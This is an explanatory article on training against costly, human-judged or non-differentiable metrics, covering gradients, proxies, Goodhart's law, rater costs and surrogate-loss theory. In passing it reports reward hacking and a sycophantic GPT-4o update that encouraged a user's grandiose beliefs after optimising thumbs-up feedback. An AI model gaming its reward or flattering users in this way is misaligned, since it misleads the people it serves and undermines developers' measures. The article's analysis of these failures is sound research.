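# Metrics that cannot be optimised directly: costly, human-judged and non-differentiable objectives

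## What training needs from a metric

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that scores a system's behaviour, for example by the share of photographs an image classifier labels correctly or by how helpful people find a chatbot's answers. The metric developers most want a system to do well on is their target metric, but they often cannot use it for training. People may have to judge every answer by hand, which takes time and money, or the score may be only a pass or fail, which does not show what to change. Developers then train the system on another measure, called a proxy, and hope that the target metric improves too.

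Both difficulties come from the way neural networks learn.

### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. DeepSeek-AI's language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). To train a network, developers choose a loss, a number that gets smaller as the network's output gets better. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

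A formula with two parameters shows how. It predicts w × x + b from an input x, and w and b both start at 1. The training data has one example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 7. The formula gives 3, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is −16 for w and −8 for b. A tiny increase in w therefore lowers the loss by 16 times that increase, and a tiny increase in b lowers it by 8 times. The two slopes together are the gradient.

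Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope, by an amount proportional to the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w goes up by 0.8 and b by 0.4. The formula now predicts 5, and the loss drops from 16 to 4. A second step lowers the loss to 1.

Real training repeats this at a much larger scale. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a prediction to score for nearly every one.

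A computer could find the gradient by nudging one parameter, recomputing the loss, restoring the parameter and moving on to the next. This would take two extra evaluations for the toy formula, but 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro before the first step. Reverse-mode differentiation, called backpropagation when the formula is a neural network, avoids this. The computer runs the calculation forward once, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back from the loss to the parameters, getting every slope in one sweep. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same comparison for physical simulations, where nudging needs a separate run for each parameter and the backward method needs two runs however many parameters there are. The backward method uses more memory, though. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that supply gradients,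 point out that the backward sweep needs the intermediate states of the forward run, in reverse order.

All this assumes that the loss changes smoothly as the parameters change. Suppose the developer of the toy formula cares only whether the prediction is within 1 of the right answer, and scores it 1 if it is and 0 if not. At the starting point, the prediction is 3 and the score is 0. Raising w to 1.01 changes the prediction to 3.02, but the score is still 0. Both slopes are zero, so gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged, even though the formula is badly wrong and easy to fix. The score changes only when the prediction reaches 6, where it jumps from 0 to 1 and its slope is undefined.

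Strictly speaking, such a score is non-differentiable only at the jump. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, for any measure whose gradient is missing or is zero almost everywhere. Many common metrics fit this description, including accuracy, which counts right answers and usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly. *AlignedHPO* (2026), a paper on tuning the settings of a loss, states that evaluation metrics are often non-differentiable and that the conventional losses used in their place do not necessarily follow them closely.

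### Cost and differentiability are separate obstacles

To train a model by gradient descent, developers must be able to evaluate the metric a very large number of times, and each evaluation must indicate how to change the model's parameters to improve the score. A metric can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

| | Supplies a gradient | Supplies no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to evaluate | Cross-entropy: how much probability a language model gave to the token that came next | Unit tests: whether a program returns the right outputs |
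| Costly to evaluate | A differentiable physics simulation | A person's verdict on whether an answer is helpful |

Language models that learn from raw text train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gave it 0.6 scores 0.51, so even a small improvement changes the score. The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to mark the predictions.

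People seldom want low cross-entropy for its own sake. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* described cross-entropy as still the company's main measure of progress in pretraining. On OpenAI's own code, the figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. But the post also says that the measure "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". For instance, letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but leaves the figure unchanged. Cross-entropy is the metric that suits gradient descent best, but it is a proxy, and it is still used because falls in it have tended to bring new abilities.

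Unit tests are small checks that run a program and compare its output with the correct one. They cost very little to run, but a failed test does not show which of a model's parameters to change, or which way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how far running many cheap checks can make up for this. To train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's engineers used a compiler to run its answers to programming problems against test cases, and simple rules to check its answers in mathematics. They worked out which way to change the parameters by sampling 16 answers to each question and comparing the scores. The run took 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million scored outputs. During training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

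Science and engineering also have the opposite case, a metric that has a gradient but takes a long time to compute. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rewrote a global model of the ocean and its sea ice in a programming framework that computes derivatives automatically. One backward pass computes how a result of the simulation responds to a parameter at every point of the model's mesh. But the model simulates about 113 years a day on four high-end chips, so a single forward run over the years 1958 to 2019, for comparison with observations, takes about 13 hours. Making 10,400 such runs one after another, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had training steps, would take more than 15 years.

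Which column a metric belongs in can depend as much on the software as on what is being measured. The original ocean model, written in Fortran, solves the same equations but has no backward pass. Researchers have mostly tuned such models without gradients. Even when a gradient is available, it may not help. Shu and colleagues warn that following even an exact gradient in steps of practical size can fail to improve a design, and they review evidence that methods that use only scores sometimes do better. Collisions and friction are particularly difficult because motion changes abruptly when bodies touch.

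Human judgement has both defects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of judging professional work. Experienced practitioners in 44 occupations compared reports, spreadsheets and other work products made by AI models with those made by human experts. Reviewing one model output took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, which probably understates what such experienced people charge. At that rate, grading 5.3 million outputs would cost about $458 million and occupy about 4,800 experts for a year.

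That is close to a worst case, because GDPval's tasks are long and most judgements are quicker. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game. A typical comparison took 3 to 5 seconds. Even at that speed, they judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the whole training signal, and wanted to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. Human judgement would not be differentiable even if it were free, because an expert's preference for one report over another does not show how any parameter should change.

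### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In April 2022 OpenAI published *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, a post about objectives that are difficult or costly to measure, such as how helpful a response is or how factually accurate a claim is. People have to check these carefully, so OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences and optimised its score instead. That score is a proxy, a measure that developers optimise in place of the target metric. OpenAI stresses that developers must keep checking performance on the true objective.

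The reason is Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying observation about monetary policy in 1975. For example, a reward model might be mostly right but slightly too favourable to long answers. Among ordinary answers, the error hardly matters, and those with high scores are mostly good. But a hard enough search for the highest score will find answers that score well because they are long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the law to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explaining that because the proxy is imperfect, pushing its score too high can make true performance worse. Similarly, DeepSeek's engineers kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking,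 in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

To study the effect, researchers need to measure how much optimisation has taken place, so they treat the model in training as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions from observations. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training shifts probability towards answers with high scores.

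The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Suppose that a model at first answers a certain question "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half, and that after training it answers "yes" nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, about 0.37. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms as the bit belongs to logarithms in base 2.

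To illustrate larger values, OpenAI's post describes drawing answers from the original model until one falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in that set. Accepting only answers that the proxy ranks in the top tenth therefore gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and accepting only the top hundredth gives 4.6 nats. The divergence is the same whether those answers are really better or only score well on the proxy, so OpenAI also tracks how the average true objective under the new policy changes as the divergence grows.

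### When the judgement itself is wrong

That analysis treats the true objective as known. OpenAI's post acknowledges that human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about, but sets that problem aside. This is a third problem, separate from cost and the missing gradient, and a larger budget or a smoother score would not solve it.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on training models with human feedback, the update used a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the main rewards in training. The clicks were a proxy, and optimising them led to the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes. The checks on the update also included human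 judgments, but these did not stop it. Offline benchmarks looked good, and testers preferred the new model in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of people. Expert testers did warn that the model "felt off". Running the A/B test on ten times as many people would probably have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

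## Working out what stands in the way

The right remedy depends on the obstacle. A bigger test, for example, helps when the only problem is noisy ratings. The answers to four questions about how a metric produces its score show whether gradient descent can use it, and some arithmetic shows whether the budget allows enough evaluations.

### Does a tiny change in a parameter change the score?

For example, a spam filter with a single weight, w, might give an email with x links a spam probability of σ(wx − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The filter marks the email as spam if this probability is above 0.5, which happens when wx is greater than 2. The data are four emails with one, two, three and four links. The first two are legitimate, and the last two are spam.

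The table compares accuracy with log loss, which is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no prediction.

| w | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75% | 0.476 |
| 0.61 | 75% | 0.470 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 0.424 |

Moving w from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the log loss but does not change accuracy. Accuracy changes only when w passes 0.5, 0.667, 1 or 2, because the predicted class of one email changes at each of those values. Everywhere else, the slope of accuracy is zero. With a million emails, accuracy would change in more and smaller steps, but the slope between them would still be zero.

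The best weight also differs slightly between the two measures. Any w between 0.667 and 1 gets all four emails right, but log loss is lowest at about 1.003, where the filter wrongly flags the email with two links. This kind of mismatch is a drawback of using a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that developers compute from the same labelled data.

*Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) lists several other metrics with the same defect. One is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In the spam example, AUC equals 1 for every positive w because the order of the emails never changes. Recall@k, used in image search, has the same defect. It is the share of all relevant images that appear in the top k results. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (Patel, 2023) gives a case where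 a slight change in similarity scores swaps two images and alters recall, while a much larger change that preserves the order leaves recall the same.

Sometimes the difficulty is only in the programming. In object detection, the goal is often a high ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to the total area they cover. Patel points out that this ratio is easy to make differentiable for upright boxes but awkward for rotated ones.

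A developer can check whether the score responds to the parameters by changing a few of them slightly and recomputing the score. Keeping the random seed fixed prevents chance variation from being mistaken for a response.

### Does the system make a discrete choice on the way to the score?

Even a smooth scorer gives a language model no gradient if the system picks words before scoring them, because backpropagation stops at the choice. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below 0.6. Say it draws 0.35. Raising the probability of "yes" to 0.61 would not change the word, so the scorer would receive the same text and return the same score.

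The average score over many draws does respond to the change. If "yes" earns 1 point and "no" earns 0, the average is 0.60 before the change and 0.61 after it. The metric therefore has a slope, although no single answer reveals it. Policy gradients rely on this slope when they use sampled outputs and their scores to estimate how to change the parameters. This is why DeepSeek's engineers could train on compiler feedback.

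Always taking the most probable word removes that option. The output then changes only when a different word becomes the most probable, so the score is flat again between those changes. Patel describes the effect in systems that read words in photographs. These systems choose the most likely character at each position, and researchers score them by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the result. Two wrong readings can have the same edit distance and very different cross-entropy. Even when a reading is correct and its edit distance is zero, cross-entropy still penalises the model until it is very confident.

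### Does the metric add up over examples?

Accuracy on a thousand emails is the average of a thousand separate marks. Other metrics exist only for the whole set, and *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) calls them non-decomposable. The best known is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) with recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016) gives a general formula in terms of counts, which for F1 reduces to

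F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of spam emails caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of spam emails missed. Here is a filter's record on two invented batches of 100 emails.

| | Caught | False alarms | Missed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Batch B | 1 | 0 | 9 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Average of A and B | | | | 85.5% | 0.49 |
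| All 200 emails together | 41 | 10 | 19 | 85.5% | 0.74 |

Averaging the two batches' accuracies gives the accuracy on all 200 emails, but averaging their F1 scores gives a number far from the F1 on all 200. How much a single email affects F1 also depends on the other emails in its batch. Catching one more spam email adds one percentage point to the accuracy of either batch, but it adds 0.012 to F1 in batch A and 0.152 in batch B.

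Developers train networks on small batches and rely on the batch gradients averaging out to the gradient for the whole data set. F1 gradients don't average out this way, even if a developer replaces the counts with smooth approximations. Training batch by batch would increase the average of the batch F1 scores, which is different from the F1 score for the whole data set.

The 2015 work on non-decomposable metrics cites proofs that, for many such metrics, the best classifier on a very large test set just compares each example's probability of being positive with a cut-off. Only the cut-off depends on the metric. A developer can therefore train on log loss and choose the cut-off afterwards.

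Suppose a filter correctly estimates that 100 emails each have a 90% chance of being spam, 200 have a 40% chance and 700 have a 1% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags the first group, catches 90 of the 177 spam emails and scores an F1 of 0.65. With a cut-off of 30%, it also flags the second group, which raises F1 to 0.71 but lowers accuracy from 90.3% to 86.3%.

### Is the scorer a black box?

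A black box returns a score without usable information about how the score depends on the input. For example, a machine that pulls a metal bar until it breaks gives only a number for the bar's strength. The strength may vary smoothly with the alloy's recipe, in which case a gradient exists, but the machine doesn't provide it. Changing each ingredient slightly in turn would recover the gradient for a recipe with six ingredients, but a large network has too many parameters for this to be practical.

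Human judgment is also a black box, and formulas designed to approximate it can do badly. Patel's example is image compression, where the aim is a small file that looks like the original. On one photograph, a standard similarity formula called MS-SSIM was used to rank four compression methods. Five human evaluations put the method it ranked second in last place and the one it ranked third in first place. In larger tests, where people picked which of two compressed images was closer to the original, MS-SSIM and another common formula predicted their choices only slightly better than chance.

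A metric can fail more than one of these tests. When people rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, the model chooses discrete words, the rating changes in whole steps, and the rater is a black box. Cross-entropy on a fixed text, by contrast, passes all four tests.

### What is impossible and what is only hard

Where the slope is zero, more computing won't show which direction to move. But a metric without a gradient still has a best value, and another kind of search may find it. This is easy for the spam filter with one weight. Accuracy is constant on each of five ranges of w, so trying one value from each range is enough to find the best accuracy.

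He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, do the same for linear classifiers with several weights. A linear classifier, or halfspace, adds up weighted features and checks whether the total passes a threshold, which divides the data in two with a flat surface. There are at most about 1.1 million ways to divide 150 points in three dimensions like this, so a search through them is guaranteed to finish. Their algorithm finds the division with the fewest errors in at most 1.2 seconds, and they put the worst case for an earlier exact method at nearly 317 years.

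The obstacle is the number of features, because the running time for N examples with D features grows as N^(D+1). If that rate held, 150 examples with ten features could take about 65 million years.

A much faster algorithm probably does not exist, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so P would equal NP. That question is still open, but few complexity theorists expect the answer to be yes. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

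Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data that a very simple rule, such as "spam if the email has a link and the sender is unknown", fits almost perfectly. Even when a rule of this type is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51%. Always predicting the more common label is enough to get 50%. The earliest proofs ruled out only guarantees very close to the optimum, such as 261/262 of the best possible accuracy.

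The theorem covers only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that nobody had yet proved NP-hardness for algorithms that can return any kind of classifier, such as a neural network. Its own result for such algorithms relies on a separate assumption about random logical formulas.

Well-behaved data does not remove the difficulty either. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study features that follow independent bell curves, with labels that can be wrong in any pattern. They prove that no fast algorithm can always find a linear classifier whose error rate is within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the lowest possible, where d is the number of features and c is any positive number. The proof assumes that telling noisy linear equations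 from random numbers, a problem called Learning With Errors, takes close to exponential time.

Assumptions of this sort can fail. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) shows that, if P differs from NP, no fast algorithm can always keep a linear classifier's errors within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Its stronger bound relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation", so the stronger bound has lost its support.

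Learning With Errors seems more secure. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic's models found a theoretical quantum attack on some related problems that involve lattices with extra structure. Three companion papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which the standard version of Learning With Errors is based on.

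All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that succeeds on every data set, but are little help in judging whether a particular data set is hard. When some linear classifier fits the data perfectly, fast algorithms find one, and Feldman and colleagues note that random labelling errors are manageable too. The results are a reason to give up on an exact general method, but they do not imply that training with a surrogate loss will fail.

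### What the judgements would cost

When a metric depends on human judgement, the cost of labour may rule out optimising it directly, whether or not the mathematics would allow it. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each and one human judgement per answer. That is 1.6 million judgements. At 3 minutes each, they would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people at 2,000 hours each.

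Hourly prices vary widely. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants in its online studies at least $12 an hour and adds a 42.857% fee for companies, bringing the total to $17.14. Specialists cost far more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, puts average hourly pay at $31 for all AI trainers and $111 at Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to physicists and $120 to software engineers.

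Pay depends on location as well as expertise. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports research by Julián Posada of Yale University on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

| Raters | Price per hour | Cost of 80,000 hours |
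|---|---|---|
| Outlier, Tagalog work in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | $0.6 million |
| Prolific, recommended minimum plus company fee | $17.14 | $1.4 million |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.5 million |
| Mercor average | $111 | $8.9 million |
| Outlier, doctors in the United States | up to $180 | $14.4 million |
| Civil rights attorneys, top advertised rate | $400 | $32 million |

Except for Prolific's, these figures are what workers receive or what advertisements promise them, so a laboratory that hires through a platform probably pays more. Workers can also earn far less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a company that offered €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers described earning as little as €3. Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ* quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who doubts that well-paid experts do more than a small part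 of the work.

Unusable answers raise the cost of human judgments. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. They had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Locally recruited students cost $68.75, more than the crowdworkers' initial rate but less than their cost per 100 usable examples. If the invented run wasted work at the same rate as that crowd, its $1.4 million cost on Prolific would rise to $3.1 million.

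The other big factor in the cost is the length of each judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for 5,000 TikTok comments cost $416, or about 8 cents each. At that price, 1.6 million judgements would cost about $133,000. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, and at that rate the same 1.6 million would cost about $1,700. The saving makes a model judge attractive, but its labels are a proxy for the human ones.

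The professional tasks in GDPval are at the other extreme. To test one model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which took 1,980 comparisons just to measure the model. They also found that the average task took an expert 404 minutes to do, about 3.7 times as long as reviewing a model's attempt at it.

### How far raters agree

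A single judgement also provides little information for its price, because another rater might have disagreed. When raters for *TaP* (2025) chose between two chatbot answers or called a tie, they agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. The experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance gives 50%, 75% agreement is a kappa of 0.5. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects reached only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration.

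Human judges seem to agree more when the question is narrower. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.79 among experts who gave yes-or-no judgments on whether texts were politically neutral. Agreement was worse in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where graders wrote their own marking criteria for business cases. Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

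Human judges can disagree by more than the improvement a developer hopes to see. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether written guidance improved AI analyses of lung cancer data. The two experts' ratings of overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, while the guidance appeared to add 0.39. The sample was small, and the data cannot show whether the guidance worked.

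Extra raters reduce this kind of noise but add hours of work. If every comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each rater is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Using three raters would bring the invented run to 240,000 hours. Extra raters do not correct a bias that most people share, as in the GPT-4o tests. Agreement also does not show that raters can assess the work, which is a separate obstacle when a model's output is too difficult for them to judge.

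### How long the verdict takes

In reinforcement learning, people have to judge the answers in sequence, because each batch comes from the current version of the model and the next update has to wait for their judgements. Suppose the invented run makes 100 updates, each from 1,000 prompts. Each update then needs 16,000 judgements. If 1,000 raters start immediately and never pause, they finish each batch in 48 minutes, and the whole run spends 80 hours waiting for them.

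Real studies are slower. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students needed several weeks. Waiting for 100 updates would take 200 days at two days each, or nearly six years at three weeks each.

Some target metrics are slow to measure, no matter who does the judging. If a medical system's advice is judged by whether patients are alive five years later, ten updates in sequence would take 50 years. A bigger budget could pay for more patients at once, but it could not shorten the wait. Developers would have to train on the records of past patients, or on an early sign such as whether a tumour shrank. An early sign is a proxy, and it can mislead if some treatments shrink tumours without prolonging lives.

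### Matching obstacles to workarounds

Removing one obstacle can make another worse. For example, a policy gradient works with sampled words and a black-box scorer, but it needs so many scores that the cost of each one matters more. In the table, a judge model is a language model that developers prompt to score outputs.

| Obstacle | How to recognise it | Workarounds that remove it |
|---|---|---|
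| Zero gradient | Small changes to the parameters leave the score exactly the same | Train on a surrogate loss |
| Discrete choice | The system picks words, moves or items before anything scores them | Use a policy gradient, or a smooth approximation of the choice |
| No sum over examples | Batch scores do not average to the score on the whole set | Train on log loss and then choose the cut-off, or use a smooth version of the metric on large batches |
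| Black-box scorer | The score arrives without a usable formula | Use a policy gradient if scores are cheap, or a reward model or judge model if they are not |
| Cost | Judgements × time × hourly price exceeds the budget | Use a reward model or judge model, or choose a few real evaluations carefully |
| Noise | Raters often disagree about the same output | Ask a narrower question, or use several raters for each output |
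| Delay | The result arrives long after the next update is due | Train on past records, or on an early sign that predicts the result |
| Work beyond the raters | Raters cannot tell good work from bad, even with plenty of time | Give raters help with checking the work |

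## Replacing the metric with a differentiable loss

When a metric has a zero gradient, the usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss instead, but lowering the surrogate does not always improve the metric. Statisticians have worked out when it does for common surrogates, and the conditions are narrower than one might expect from the method's popularity.

### Two smooth stand-ins for the error rate

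A spam filter gives each email a score, which is positive for "spam" and negative for "legitimate". The margin is the score multiplied by 1 if the email is spam and by −1 if it is legitimate. A positive margin means the filter was right, and the larger it is, the more the score would have to change to make the filter wrong.

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) lists common surrogates for the 0-1 loss, including the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The logistic loss is the log loss from the earlier spam example, written in terms of the margin.

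| Margin | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Plotted against the margin, the 0-1 loss is a step, flat at 1 when the margin is negative and flat at 0 when it is positive. The hinge loss is a straight line that slopes down to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. The logistic loss is a smooth curve that is almost straight on the far left and flattens towards zero on the right without reaching it. Both surrogates slope downwards wherever the answer is wrong, which gives gradient descent a direction to move in.

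Both are also convex, which means that their graphs never bend downwards. For a linear classifier, this rules out false valleys where training could get stuck. As Mao and colleagues point out, finding the lowest surrogate loss then takes polynomial time, whereas optimising the metric itself is NP-hard. (Neural networks lose this benefit, because their scores depend on the parameters in a more complicated way.)

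The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so if the average hinge loss is 0.05, the error rate is at most 5%. But an average of 0.6 allows an error rate of up to 60%, so this bound is useful only when the average hinge loss is close to zero.

### Bayes-consistency

A better guarantee comes from comparing the best classifiers under each loss. Suppose that 70% of the emails with a certain wording are spam. The most accurate answer for all of them is "spam". If they all get the score s, their average logistic loss is

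0.7 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^s),

which is lowest at s = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is positive, so the answer is again "spam". For any probability p, the best score is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p is above one half. The hinge loss leads to the same answers, with a best score of 1 when p is above one half and −1 when it is below. But its best score is 1 whether p is 0.6 or 0.9, so unlike the logistic score it can't be converted back into a probability.

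A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if driving its expected loss to its minimum over all functions also drives the target loss to its minimum. For convex losses of the margin, a simple test is whether the slope at a margin of zero is negative. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues rely on this test in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (2014). The slope is −1 for the hinge loss and −0.5 for the logistic loss, so both pass.

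Mao and colleagues object that this property describes only the limit of a sequence of ever better classifiers, and only when the classifier can be any function. A developer, however, has limited data and a particular kind of model.

### When the best line for log loss is not the most accurate

Restricting the filter to a particular kind of model can make the results much worse. Suppose a mailbox contains 60 legitimate emails with no links, 30 spam emails with two links each and 10 legitimate newsletters with 20 links each. The filter's score is wx + b, where x is the number of links. It can therefore flag emails with more or fewer than some number of links, but it cannot pick out a range in the middle. The most accurate choice is to flag every email that has a link. This catches all the spam, wrongly flags the newsletters and gets 90% of the emails right.

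Training on log loss gives a different filter. The loss is lowest when w is about −0.027 and b is about −0.78. The estimated probability of spam is then 31% for emails with no links, 30% for emails with two and 21% for the newsletters. None of these is above 50%, so the filter flags nothing and classifies only 70% of the emails correctly.

A filter with w = 2 and b = −2 gets 90% right, but its average log loss is 3.91, against 0.61 for the filter that flags nothing. The high loss comes from the newsletters, each of which gets a score of 38 and adds about 38 to the total loss. Smaller weights don't solve the problem, because every filter that gets 90% right has an average log loss of at least 0.69.

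More data would not help either, because a million emails in the same proportions would give the same line. A more flexible model would help. If it could score each number of links separately, it could classify every email correctly and push its log loss arbitrarily close to zero. Log loss is Bayes-consistent, but that guarantee holds only when the model is flexible enough, and the developer's line is not.

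*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves that, for every convex surrogate loss, there are data sets where some linear classifier classifies almost every example correctly, but the one with the lowest loss misclassifies almost every example. In the data sets the paper constructs, most examples lie very close to the dividing line, where mistakes add little to the loss.

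Data like that may be rare. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proves that minimising a surrogate loss gives a classifier that makes almost no errors on the clean data if a line separates the two classes with a small gap and each class forms a single roundish cloud. This holds even if an adversary has mislabelled a constant fraction of the examples. The theorem does not apply to the mailbox because its legitimate emails form two distant clumps.

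### A guarantee for the model in use

H-consistency bounds are a reply to the objection about models. H stands for the hypothesis set, meaning all the classifiers that the developer's training could produce, such as all linear ones. The bound states that, for every classifier h in H,

T(h) − T\*(H) + M_T(H) ≤ Γ(S(h) − S\*(H) + M_S(H)).

- T(h) is the expected target loss of h, here its error rate, and S(h) is its expected surrogate loss.
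- T\*(H) and S\*(H) are the lowest values that any classifier in H can reach, so each difference measures how far h falls short of the best available model.
- M_T(H) and M_S(H) are the minimizability gaps. Each is the extra loss that comes from having to use one classifier for all inputs, compared with choosing the best classifier in H afresh for each input.
- Γ is a function that starts at zero, never decreases and depends on the surrogate. It is √(2t) for the logistic loss and t for the hinge loss.

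If both gaps are zero and training has brought the logistic loss to within 0.02 of the best possible, the error rate is guaranteed to be within √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, of its own best possible value. To guarantee 2 points, the logistic loss must come within 0.0002 of its best possible value, while the hinge loss only has to come within 0.02. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) finds that this square-root relationship is typical of commonly used smooth losses, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses that avoid it.

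The bound applies to any classifier in H, including one whose training stopped early. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that Bayes-consistency gives no guarantee for a classifier that only comes close to the lowest loss.

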